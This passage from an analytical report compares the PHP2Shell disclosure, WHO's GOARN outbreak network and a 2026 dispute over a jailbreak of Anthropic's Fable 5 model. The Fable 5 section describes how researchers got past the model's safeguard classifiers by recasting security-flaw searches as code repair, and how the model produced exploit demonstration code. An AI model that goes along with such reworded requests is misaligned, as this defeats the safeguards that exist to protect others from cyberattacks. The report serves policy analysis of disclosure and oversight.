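According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of the more dangerous flaw in 2024, two years before the emergency, while fixing another problem. The security team considered several repairs, but each would have broken something or created a new weakness. It made decisions by consensus and could not agree. Nobody had yet shown a way to exploit the flaw, so the team dealt with more concrete problems first. The Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, called the delay "a structural failure", and the team has since begun moving to majority decisions.

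In 2026 PHP joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. The security firm Calif began an audit under the programme on 30 July and on 11 August reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and on 24 August the security company Wiz sent further ways of attacking it. This time the repair became the Foundation's top priority.

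The fix still took 71 days to reach the public. In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) explains that it touched 390 files and that developers opened it for review on 25 September. By coincidence, a 45-day deadline counted from Calif's report would have expired the same day. A 90-day deadline would have expired on 9 November.

Many people had to know in advance. The PHP project publishes source code, but most users get PHP from Linux distributors, cloud hosts and other suppliers, who each had to prepare their own version. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, adds that makers of web firewalls received information early so that they could block attacks on unpatched sites. Close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation. It came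 apart over five days:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | One of the original researchers tells the software supplier Chainguard that something is coming in PHP |
| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details; the first known exploitation attempt takes place |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers start to circulate online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake, then deletes it |
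| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes patched software |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches, a day earlier than planned |

Several of these leaks were careless rather than malicious. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that one person who posted about the flaws on the forum Hacker News had not known of any embargo and apologised afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, noted that the CVE numbers came with the wrong release time and an incorrect severity score of 10.0, but no technical details.

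Technical details mattered less than they once would have. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said his team found the flaw on the night of the hint, using an AI model and a basic prompt. Katie Moussouris writes in *PHP2Shell* (2026) that a hint amounts to disclosure when it reaches skilled people. She also argues that every additional finder makes a leak more likely. In 2008 she helped coordinate the disclosure of a serious flaw in the internet's address system, and the details of that flaw stayed secret until 13 days after the patches.

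Her point also counts against a policy that looked harmless a year earlier. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would try naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details, to help companies that depend on the product prepare for the fix. Chainguard started with about as much information as this policy would make public.

#### Who may end an embargo

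Chainguard had received the patch in advance on the condition that it wait to publish it. Lorenc decided to publish early because the flaw was easy to find, much was already public and, he said, other security vendors had confirmed attacks. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) also quotes Adermann's reply that the vendors had reported only people "probing, trying to exploit". The Foundation also objected that attackers could study Chainguard's version of the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for theirs.

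Both sides accepted that real attacks would justify an early release. PHP's advance notice, as Redmond reported, reserved the right to publish sooner if somebody found evidence of active exploitation. The two sides disagreed about whether the evidence was good enough and whether one member could decide alone. On the evidence available that night, Adermann had the better case, since failed attempts are common and the patches were only six hours away. But Lorenc's worry was reasonable. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that Amazon had recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches. That was three days before the CVE numbers leaked, so either somebody had already leaked the flaw or an attacker had found it independently.

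An AI response network would need to agree beforehand what counts as evidence of exploitation and who may end an embargo.

#### What defenders did and what followed

Some website owners shut their sites until they could install the patch. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that hundreds of sites were taken offline, including some run by governments. Others followed advice from social media, much of which was wrong. Daubois found that the most repeated recommendation, to switch off one setting, addressed only the less serious of the two flaws. None of the write-ups Daubois read included the first stopgap that PHP's official advisory gave for the more serious flaw. Volker Dusch, who coordinated communication for PHP, said that several screenshots of supposed exploits showed attacks that worked only on specially modified software.

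*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers became much more active soon after the patches came out. This activity was largely attempts. By 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). In December *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether it had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". The small amount of known damage cannot settle that, because there might have been more if so many people had not patched quickly or gone offline.

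The repair isn't finished either. Greig cites Cisco's security researchers, who estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch. PHP no longer updates versions older than 8.2. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November the project fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which stemmed from an incomplete PHP2Shell fix.

### A disclosure system for AI flaws

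In March 2025, Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They argued that outsiders often had nowhere suitable to report a flaw in a model, risked being banned or sued for looking for flaws, and tended to tell only one developer about problems that affected several. They proposed three changes.

Standard flaw reports would have every reporter fill in the same basic fields, including the system and its version, what happened, how to reproduce it, which policy it violates and who could be harmed. This would help with triage, as does the PHP team's request for the smallest script that triggers a fault. The form alone would not keep out worthless reports, because a language model can fill it in.

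Under a **legal safe harbour**, a developer would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test its models in good faith and follow published rules. In return, they would protect users' privacy and report their findings responsibly. Researchers need this promise because a developer's terms of use may forbid the prompts that a safety test requires. The promise binds only the developer that makes it, so researchers would need one from each developer whose models they test.

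**A coordination centre** would take one report and route it to every developer whose model might have the flaw. In the Greek jailbreak case, it could have retested all seven jailbreaks and contacted every company affected. PHP2Shell is a reason to route reports carefully. A jailbreak can be a few lines of text that anyone can copy, so a leaked report may contain a working attack. A cautious centre would test each model itself and send the full prompt only to developers whose models failed.

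Companies have taken up parts of the first two ideas, mostly under rules they set themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many dangerous subjects, against its newest safeguards. Later that year OpenAI offered the same sum for a prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten dangerous biology and chemistry questions, but it chose the participants and had them sign confidentiality agreements. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026. It requires attacks that hijack an AI agent to work at least half the time, and it excludes ordinary jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works one time in ten would not qualify, even though an attacker could simply repeat it. The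 Frontier Model Forum's severity scale of November 2026 gives companies a common way to rate jailbreaks, but the coordination centre remains a proposal.

### When there is no patch

A disclosure deadline gives the vendor a reason to finish a repair, but many flaws in models cannot be repaired in 45 or 90 days. Quick blocks of the kind Microsoft recommends can limit a jailbreak, but the developer usually cannot show that no other wording will work. Publishing the prompt on day 90 would then help attackers without giving users a fix to install.

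This is a strong objection to copying the software rules exactly, but a weaker one to disclosure in general. Software flaws also persist after a patch is released, as the estimate for PHP shows, and the PHP team used firewalls and temporary settings to protect people who could not update. Developers who run a model on their own servers have an advantage over PHP, since they can change the safeguards for every user at once and don't have to share the fix with 100 vendors first. A finder could agree to publish the type of flaw, the models affected and what each developer did about it, while keeping the working prompt private. That would make the claim harder for other researchers to check, though an independent coordinator who held the prompt could help.

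The objection is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer can release a safer version, but it cannot change or recall the copies people already have, and an attacker has no reason to update. A report can still warn companies that have built products on the model, so they can add their own filters or replace it.

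## The World Health Organization's outbreak network

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, coordinates the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), a network of institutions that lend experts to respond to disease outbreaks. Responders mostly look for cases and try to slow the spread, because nobody can recall or patch a virus. They also need the consent of the government of the country where they work.

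### Why WHO wanted a network

Before 2000, many organisations sent their own teams to epidemics. WHO's *GOARN marks 25 years of advancing global health emergency preparedness and response* (2025) explains that poor coordination between these teams made the response less effective, and that no single institution could handle every part of a response. On 26–28 April 2000, 121 representatives of 67 institutions met in Geneva and founded the network. Its first major outbreak was Ebola in Gulu, Uganda, that October.

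DARPA had reasoned in much the same way about computer emergencies in 1988, and WHO's network has a similar structure. WHO provides a small secretariat, the Operational Support Team, and the partner institutions provide most of the experts. A steering committee approves the work plan and admits new partners. Of its 21 members, 20 represent partners and one represents WHO, according to WHO's *GOARN*, a page from its staff manual.

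Partners must be not-for-profit, so a for-profit vaccine manufacturer cannot join. An AI network with the same rule would exclude commercial developers, who hold the logs and employ the engineers. It could still ask them for information, but it would need a separate arrangement for getting answers outside working hours.

### How a deployment runs

A deployment starts with a signal, such as a government's report, a doctor's email or a news story about unexplained deaths. The International Health Regulations, a treaty on how states handle health threats that could cross borders, allow WHO to use unofficial reports. But WHO must first ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the state refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO may tell other states what it knows.

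A risk assessment follows. If the affected country wants outside experts, its health authorities ask for them through WHO, and the Operational Support Team sends a request for assistance to the partners. The request describes the outbreak, the skills and languages needed and the likely length of the mission. At each partner institution, a contact person, known as a focal point, looks for suitable colleagues and uploads their CVs.

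The requesting country's authorities, rather than WHO, choose among the candidates, according to Loi's (2025) slides on the network's procedures, *IOA Network Session*. This makes sense for a disease outbreak, since the ministry has to work with these people and is responsible for the patients. But an AI developer that chose the outsiders to examine its own model would have a conflict of interest.

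The chosen experts have a medical check-up, complete security training and receive a briefing. In the field they join WHO's team, under the health ministry's leadership. Afterwards they write a mission report and attend a debriefing. Missions usually last four to eight weeks, according to WHO's manual. In WHO's Western Pacific region, which includes China, Japan and Australia, the median mission between 2000 and 2024 lasted 27 days.

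### Who pays, and who controls what the experts publish

WHO gives each expert a consultant's contract worth one US dollar. The contract exists to provide insurance and security cover, and the expert's home institution goes on paying the salary and benefits. WHO's *Important information on Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) Missions* (2018) sets out the other terms:

- WHO pays for economy-class flights and a daily allowance for food, lodging and local transport.
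- Its basic insurance covers up to $50,000 of emergency medical costs per event, including up to $10,000 for evacuation.
- If an expert dies in an accident, the insurance pays three times a reference salary, or about $437,000 at the 2017 rate.
- It covers war and terrorism, but not nuclear, chemical or biological risks.

The home institution also has to find somebody to do the expert's normal job. This is easier for a large public health agency than for a small laboratory, so membership figures are a poor guide to how many people could leave next week. In roughly its first 24 years, GOARN organised 408 missions to, from or within the Western Pacific region, and only 64 partners supplied all of them.

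The experts are not independent investigators. WHO requires them to put the rules of the office they are sent to above their employer's. They need clearance before publishing anything scientific about the mission, and the incident manager clears their final report, which normally goes to the health ministry, WHO and partners. These terms help keep a government's trust, but they would not suit an AI investigation meant to tell the public whether a company's account was true.

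According to Loi, GOARN had sent people on about 3,600 deployments in 184 operations by the end of 2024, totalling about 117,000 days in the field. That is about 13 people on an average day. The country's own staff do most of the work in any outbreak, and WHO describes GOARN's present role as filling critical gaps rather than sending large numbers of foreigners in every discipline. In the Western Pacific, half of the deployments were for epidemiology and surveillance, with laboratory support a distant second.

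### Four questions that decide whether a state must report

The International Health Regulations also specify when states must report. Smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, a new type of human influenza and SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) always require notification. For other events, including those of unknown cause, officials answer four questions in Annex 2. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of making its assessment.

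The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 shows how the test works. On 5 May, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, in the province of Ituri, as WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) records. Ten days later, a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed that the cause was Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus. With the facts in that report and in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), one could answer the questions like this:

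| Question in Annex 2 | On 5 May | By 17 May |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Yes: high mortality, with four health workers dead within four days | Yes: 80 suspected deaths |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes: nobody knows what the illness is | Yes: it is a species of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Probably: many people travel through the area | Yes: two travellers have tested positive in Kampala, Uganda |
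| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Unclear | Yes: WHO is already urging countries not to close their borders |

Two answers were yes on the first day, before anyone had identified the virus. Officials can report on suspicion, without waiting for a diagnosis. This is the test's main strength and one reason some people have proposed a similar rule for AI incidents.

Its weakness is that the government answers the questions itself, and words such as "serious" and "unusual" leave it room for interpretation. Under the fourth question, a country that expects others to stop its exports and flights is supposed to report the outbreak partly for that reason, but it also has a reason not to report, because reporting may cause those restrictions.

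Only WHO's Director-General can declare a notified event a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through its spread, and be one that may need a coordinated international response. An Emergency Committee of outside experts normally gives its advice first. On 17 May 2026, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus consulted the two countries' health ministers and declared the emergency before the committee had advised him. No Director-General had done this before, according to WHO (2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the decision.

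### SARS in 2003

The first known SARS patients fell ill in China's Guangdong province in November 2002. China had no treaty obligation to report them because the Regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO heard rumours on 10 February 2003, and the next day China reported about 300 cases of an unexplained pneumonia. On 28 February Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi, alerted colleagues to a patient with similar symptoms.

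WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and notified GOARN the next day, and the first team members were in Hong Kong on 14 March. Laboratories in several countries compared results by teleconference and on a secure website, and by mid-April they had established that the cause was a new coronavirus. The outbreak had killed 774 people, including Urbani, by the time WHO declared it contained on 5 July.

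WHO had less success where a government was reluctant. A team reached Beijing in late March but did not get permission to travel to Guangdong until 2 April. SARS was easier to contain than it might have been because patients were most infectious when they were already clearly ill, so isolating them stopped much of the spread. The SARS response is good evidence that a network can send people quickly, but weaker evidence that the same methods would have contained another disease.

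The outbreak led states to rewrite the Regulations. The new version, which includes the four questions, took effect in 2007.

### Ebola in 2014

WHO publicly reported Ebola in Guinea on 23 March 2014, about three months after the first known case. A GOARN team set out five days later and found the situation severe. In May the disease spread to Sierra Leone. On 23 June GOARN's steering committee urged WHO to lead the response more strongly, arguing that no other agency had the staff and resources to do so. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the first public report. By then the affected countries had counted more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths.

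The experts had arrived early, and the delay occurred at more senior levels. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam, reported to WHO in July 2015 and found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency. It concluded that WHO had neither the capacity nor the organisational culture for a full emergency response, and that its leaders had been slow to challenge governments. The panel also blamed member states, many of which had not built the surveillance systems they had promised under the Regulations. Nearly a quarter had imposed travel bans or other measures that went beyond WHO's advice.

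A second panel, convened by Harvard University and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, published similar criticisms in *The Lancet* that November. It wanted the Emergency Committee to publish its minutes and WHO to be better protected from political pressure. The Associated Press had found evidence of such pressure in internal emails. It reported in March 2015 that senior WHO officials discussed an emergency declaration in June 2014 but worried that it would anger the affected countries and damage their economies.

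WHO then created a contingency fund with a target of $100 million so it could start work before donors responded to an appeal. In 2016 it also set up a single emergencies programme with its own chain of command.

### A fast declaration and a late discovery in 2026

| | SARS | Ebola, West Africa | Ebola, Central Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known or estimated case | November 2002 | December 2013 | About 1 April 2026, possibly earlier |
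| First report to or by WHO | 10 February 2003 | 23 March 2014 | 5 May 2026 |
| Global alert or emergency | 12 March 2003 | 8 August 2014 | 17 May 2026 |
| Deaths | 774 | 11,325 | 5,678 by 17 November 2026 |

In 2026 WHO declared an emergency two days after the laboratory result, avoiding the delay of 2014. But the outbreak was already large. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) counted 246 suspected cases at the time of international confirmation, five times as many as in West Africa at the same stage. The tests most widely available in the country did not reliably detect Bundibugyo virus, samples had to be sent from Ituri to Kinshasa, and there was fighting in the area. Health Policy Watch's *DRC Ebola outbreak may be much larger than currently reported* quoted the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, as describing a "four-week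 detection delay".

Some critics blamed cuts in American aid for the late discovery, and others blamed WHO for sharing the news too slowly. Think Global Health could not settle how much each contributed. Money was a problem soon afterwards. The Africa Centres alleged on 28 May that donors' pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million within a week.

WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases by 17 November, with more than half of the latest deaths occurring outside treatment centres. WHO named rising insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. A prompt declaration could not make up for the weeks the virus had already been spreading, or for the lack of a vaccine. An AI response network would likewise depend on someone first noticing an incident.

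In October WHO set a goal that by 2030 every country should be able to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of it appearing. The goal is part of a five-year strategy for WHO's epidemic intelligence centre (WHO, 2026).

### The dispute over the 2009 influenza advisers

WHO has also faced the opposite accusation, that it raised an alarm too readily and for the benefit of drug companies. In April 2009 it declared an international emergency over a new H1N1 influenza virus, and on 11 June it declared a pandemic. The second declaration triggered contracts that several governments had with vaccine manufacturers.

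The Director-General had acted on the advice of an Emergency Committee. WHO kept the members' names secret, except that of the chair, John Mackenzie. He had also served on GOARN's first steering committee, a sign of how small the field is. WHO said that secrecy would protect the members from outside pressure, but it also prevented outsiders from checking whether any member had a financial interest in the decision.

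In June 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, that three experts who helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs and vaccines had received money from Roche, which makes the influenza drug Tamiflu, or from the vaccine maker GlaxoSmithKline. The guidance did not mention these ties, and WHO did not publish the declarations of interest it had collected from its advisers. The same month Paul Flynn, a British politician, argued in a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly that the response had wasted public money and frightened people without good reason.

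Critics also pointed out that, shortly before the declaration, WHO had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". They suspected that it had made a pandemic easier to declare to suit the industry. WHO answered that its formal definition had always depended on how widely a new virus spread, not on how many people it killed.

When WHO declared the pandemic over in August 2010, it published the members' names and the interests they had disclosed. Some members had ties to vaccine or drug makers.

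A committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed the affair and reported in May 2011. It found "no evidence of malfeasance" and no sign that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO for keeping the names secret and for having inadequate procedures for disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. It recommended publishing the names at the start of an emergency, setting clearer standards for appointing advisers and having an ethics officer manage conflicts.

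Fineberg's committee was probably right on the main charge. The critics had documented payments but had not shown that the payments changed any decision, and the virus had clearly spread between continents. Epidemiologists later estimated that between 150,000 and 575,000 people died in the first year, far more than the roughly 18,500 deaths that laboratories confirmed. But subtle bias in an expert's judgment is hard to detect afterwards, and secrecy had made the suspicion much harder to dispel than it might have been with disclosure in 2009.

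WHO now publishes the names of Emergency Committee members and summaries of their relevant interests. Since September 2025, the amended Regulations have also required the Director-General to tell all states who sits on the committee. WHO still relies on experts to declare their own interests, and members can still have conflicting interests after disclosing them.

### Money and staff after the US withdrawal

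The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026. It had provided 18 per cent of WHO's funding, according to The New Arab's *WHO to shed over 2,000 jobs by mid-2026, document shows* (2025). WHO cut its base budget for 2026–27 from a proposed $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. By 13 March, 2,507 staff had left, according to Sassmannshausen's report from the annual assembly of WHO's members, *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (2026).

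Emergency operations, which have a separate budget, were $553 million short. The contingency fund created after the 2014 outbreak had fallen below $20 million, less than a fifth of its target, just as the new Ebola outbreak began. By 20 May, WHO had approved $3.9 million from the fund for that response. Sassmannshausen also cites a warning from the emergencies programme's independent oversight committee, which feared that WHO was about to repeat its mistake of cutting back its emergency teams after the 2008 financial crisis.

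GOARN gained members in the same months. Its partners are institutions, not countries, so American institutions could join after the federal government had left WHO. California joined on 23 January, and Illinois, New York City and New York State announced in February that they would follow. The network had more than 360 partners, up from about 310 a year earlier, according to *WHO Welcomes US States to its Global Disease Outbreaks Network* (Cullinan, 2026). An official from California's health department now joins the network's weekly call at 5 a.m. local time (Michigan Public, 2026). The federal government had taken part in these calls for years.

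The new members can share information but may not replace the experts that federal agencies used to send. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had supplied 38 people for missions connected with the Western Pacific, one fewer than WHO's regional office there. GOARN's partners supported nine experts on six missions in that region from the start of 2026 to early September, according to WHO's *Closing health workforce gaps for emergency response* (2026).

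Home institutions pay the experts' salaries, so cuts at WHO do not directly reduce the number of experts available. The cuts do affect flights, allowances, the Geneva staff who match experts to requests, and the colleagues experts join in the field. Panama's delegate told the May assembly that more WHO staff were asking for psychological support, and Raul Thomas, an Assistant Director-General, complained that countries expected the same results from a smaller workforce.

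## The Fable 5 jailbreak dispute of June 2026

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released. US officials had no written test comparable to the one WHO's member states use to decide when an outbreak needs reporting. About a day after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to the government, an export-control order led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone. Customers regained access on 1 July.

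Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding software flaws before attackers do. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, and called this range of requests the "safety margin".

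The US government already distrusted Anthropic before the jailbreak dispute. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a quarrel over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, after which the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk". It also cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that officials had approved to receive Mythos. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. It is therefore hard to tell how much the jailbreak influenced the eventual decision.

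### From launch to restoration

Times are US Eastern.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy tells White House officials, then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, about the jailbreak |
| Friday 12 June, 13:00 | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
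| 12 June, 17:21 | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 22:00 | Both models are offline for all customers |
| Sunday 14 June | Anthropic's technical staff are in Washington for talks; security specialists publish an open letter |
| Tuesday 16 June | The talks end without agreement |
| Friday 26 June | The Commerce Department allows Mythos 5 to return to some US organisations |
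| Tuesday 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Press reports of the suspension's length vary from two to three weeks. The controls lasted 18 days by Anthropic's dates, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) gives the same figure.

Amazon had told Anthropic about the finding before it told the government, according to Herrera and Nolan. Jassy then mentioned it to White House officials on a call scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the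 White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. As Anthropic understood it, the government had been told of only one potential jailbreak.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday before the order. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and that Amodei had refused. The source at Anthropic said the 90-minute demand cited a "national security threat" without further details, and that nobody had warned the company of such a threat before. Both accounts could be partly true if officials asked first and used the words "national security" only later.

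The directive required government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use the models. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

### What the Amazon researchers did

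Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who read it at Anthropic's request. Moussouris runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. In her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to look for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code. They then converted its output by hand, in several steps, into scripts for testing the patches.

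Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, mentioned only a few minor flaws that were already known. The company's 30 June account adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

This was a jailbreak by the usual definition, because rewording the request got the model to do what it had just refused to do. Moussouris denies that it was a bypass, but she also told the Washington Examiner that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails" (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). Neither side disputes what the model did, but they disagree about how much it matters.

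### The government's and Amazon's case

Anthropic had justified selling Fable 5 by saying that its safeguards held back the abilities of Mythos, but a simple rewording had got past them. Kahn (2026) pointed out in Fortune that an attacker could use the same method to look for weaknesses in other people's software, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argued that if the safeguards were easy to jailbreak, Fable could pose the kind of foreseeable risk that would prompt a government to step in with any other technology.

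Officials also considered more than the flaws in Amazon's test. One told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This fairly answers the objection that weaker models could find the same flaws. If the flaws are easy to find, every model passes the test, and the result reveals little about what the strongest model would do with harder flaws.

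*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. That would have been a good reason to hurry, but Semafor could not find out what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Amazon seems to have behaved responsibly. It notified the developer, and it had a lot to lose from a scandal because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Politico quoted a source saying the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. It is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow.

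### The case that it was routine work

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Moussouris argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, argued more narrowly in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5 could not find all the security bugs in the whole kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, and that Amazon had not claimed it could. He said only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks.

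On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the finding was minor. It named the models it had tested, so anyone with Amazon's material could check the result, whereas the government has offered no comparable evidence of harm. The exploit demonstration weakens Anthropic's case because the company later listed exploit development among the activities it expects Fable 5 to block, so at least that request was more than a harmless one caught in the safety margin.

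Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, so Sacks was right that the company could do something about it. But the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which is largely the drawback Moussouris had predicted.

### How the triage went

It was fairly easy to establish that the report was real. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and accepted that the model had behaved as described. Moussouris read the report but does not mention repeating the tests. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan describe any government laboratory repeating them before the order.

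The severity of the finding was much harder to settle in the time available. Anthropic had compared the finding with other public models by Friday night and told officials that those models could do the same, but Anthropic was the company under scrutiny. It complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the directive did not specify the concern. A neutral laboratory could have run the same tests on several models over a weekend, but it would have needed Amazon's report.

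Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read that report. Stamos organised the open letter of 14 June, which SC Media reported went to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. About 100 security professionals had signed it by the next day. They asked the government to lift the controls and argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris also signed, but acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper. The letter is therefore weak evidence about the finding, though it is good evidence of what many specialists thought of the policy.

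Officials issued a binding order about a day after Jassy's calls. That is not too fast for a severe threat, and Microsoft's procedure also calls for containing an incident before diagnosing it. But Microsoft starts by blocking the known inputs, and 90 minutes is hardly enough to train and test a new classifier. Anthropic might have avoided the order by blocking the reported technique while it argued about the severity. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if the company had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened".

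#### An expert chosen by the company

Moussouris was well qualified to read the report. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She also helped renegotiate international export controls so that they exempted defensive security work. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes.

Moussouris was still Anthropic's choice. A company can pick a reader whose views it already knows, and it doesn't have to publicise an unwelcome opinion. She had long opposed broad controls on security tools, so her conclusion was not very surprising. However, her description of the tests is detailed, and Anthropic's later account largely agrees with it.

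The chosen expert also failed to persuade the administration, which most needed persuading. An unnamed source told Axios that it saw her as a "radical Democrat", and Kahn adds that her involvement may have inflamed the dispute. Her politics have no bearing on whether other models can find the same flaws. Still, an expert whom both sides had accepted before the emergency would have been harder to dismiss, and the government could have appointed its own expert.

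### How the models came back

Politico reported on 18 June that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint way of judging future jailbreaks. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" in a letter that cited "significant progress", Fortune (2026) reported. Fable 5 remained restricted until four days later, when the department dropped the licence requirement for both models after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

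Anthropic promised to give designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

The government does not appear to have published a technical assessment of Amazon's finding. The closest substitute is Anthropic's report that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, its view counts against the order. But the report is weak evidence of CAISI's view, because Anthropic was paraphrasing its examiner in a post announcing its own product's return.

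*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### A scale for jailbreaks

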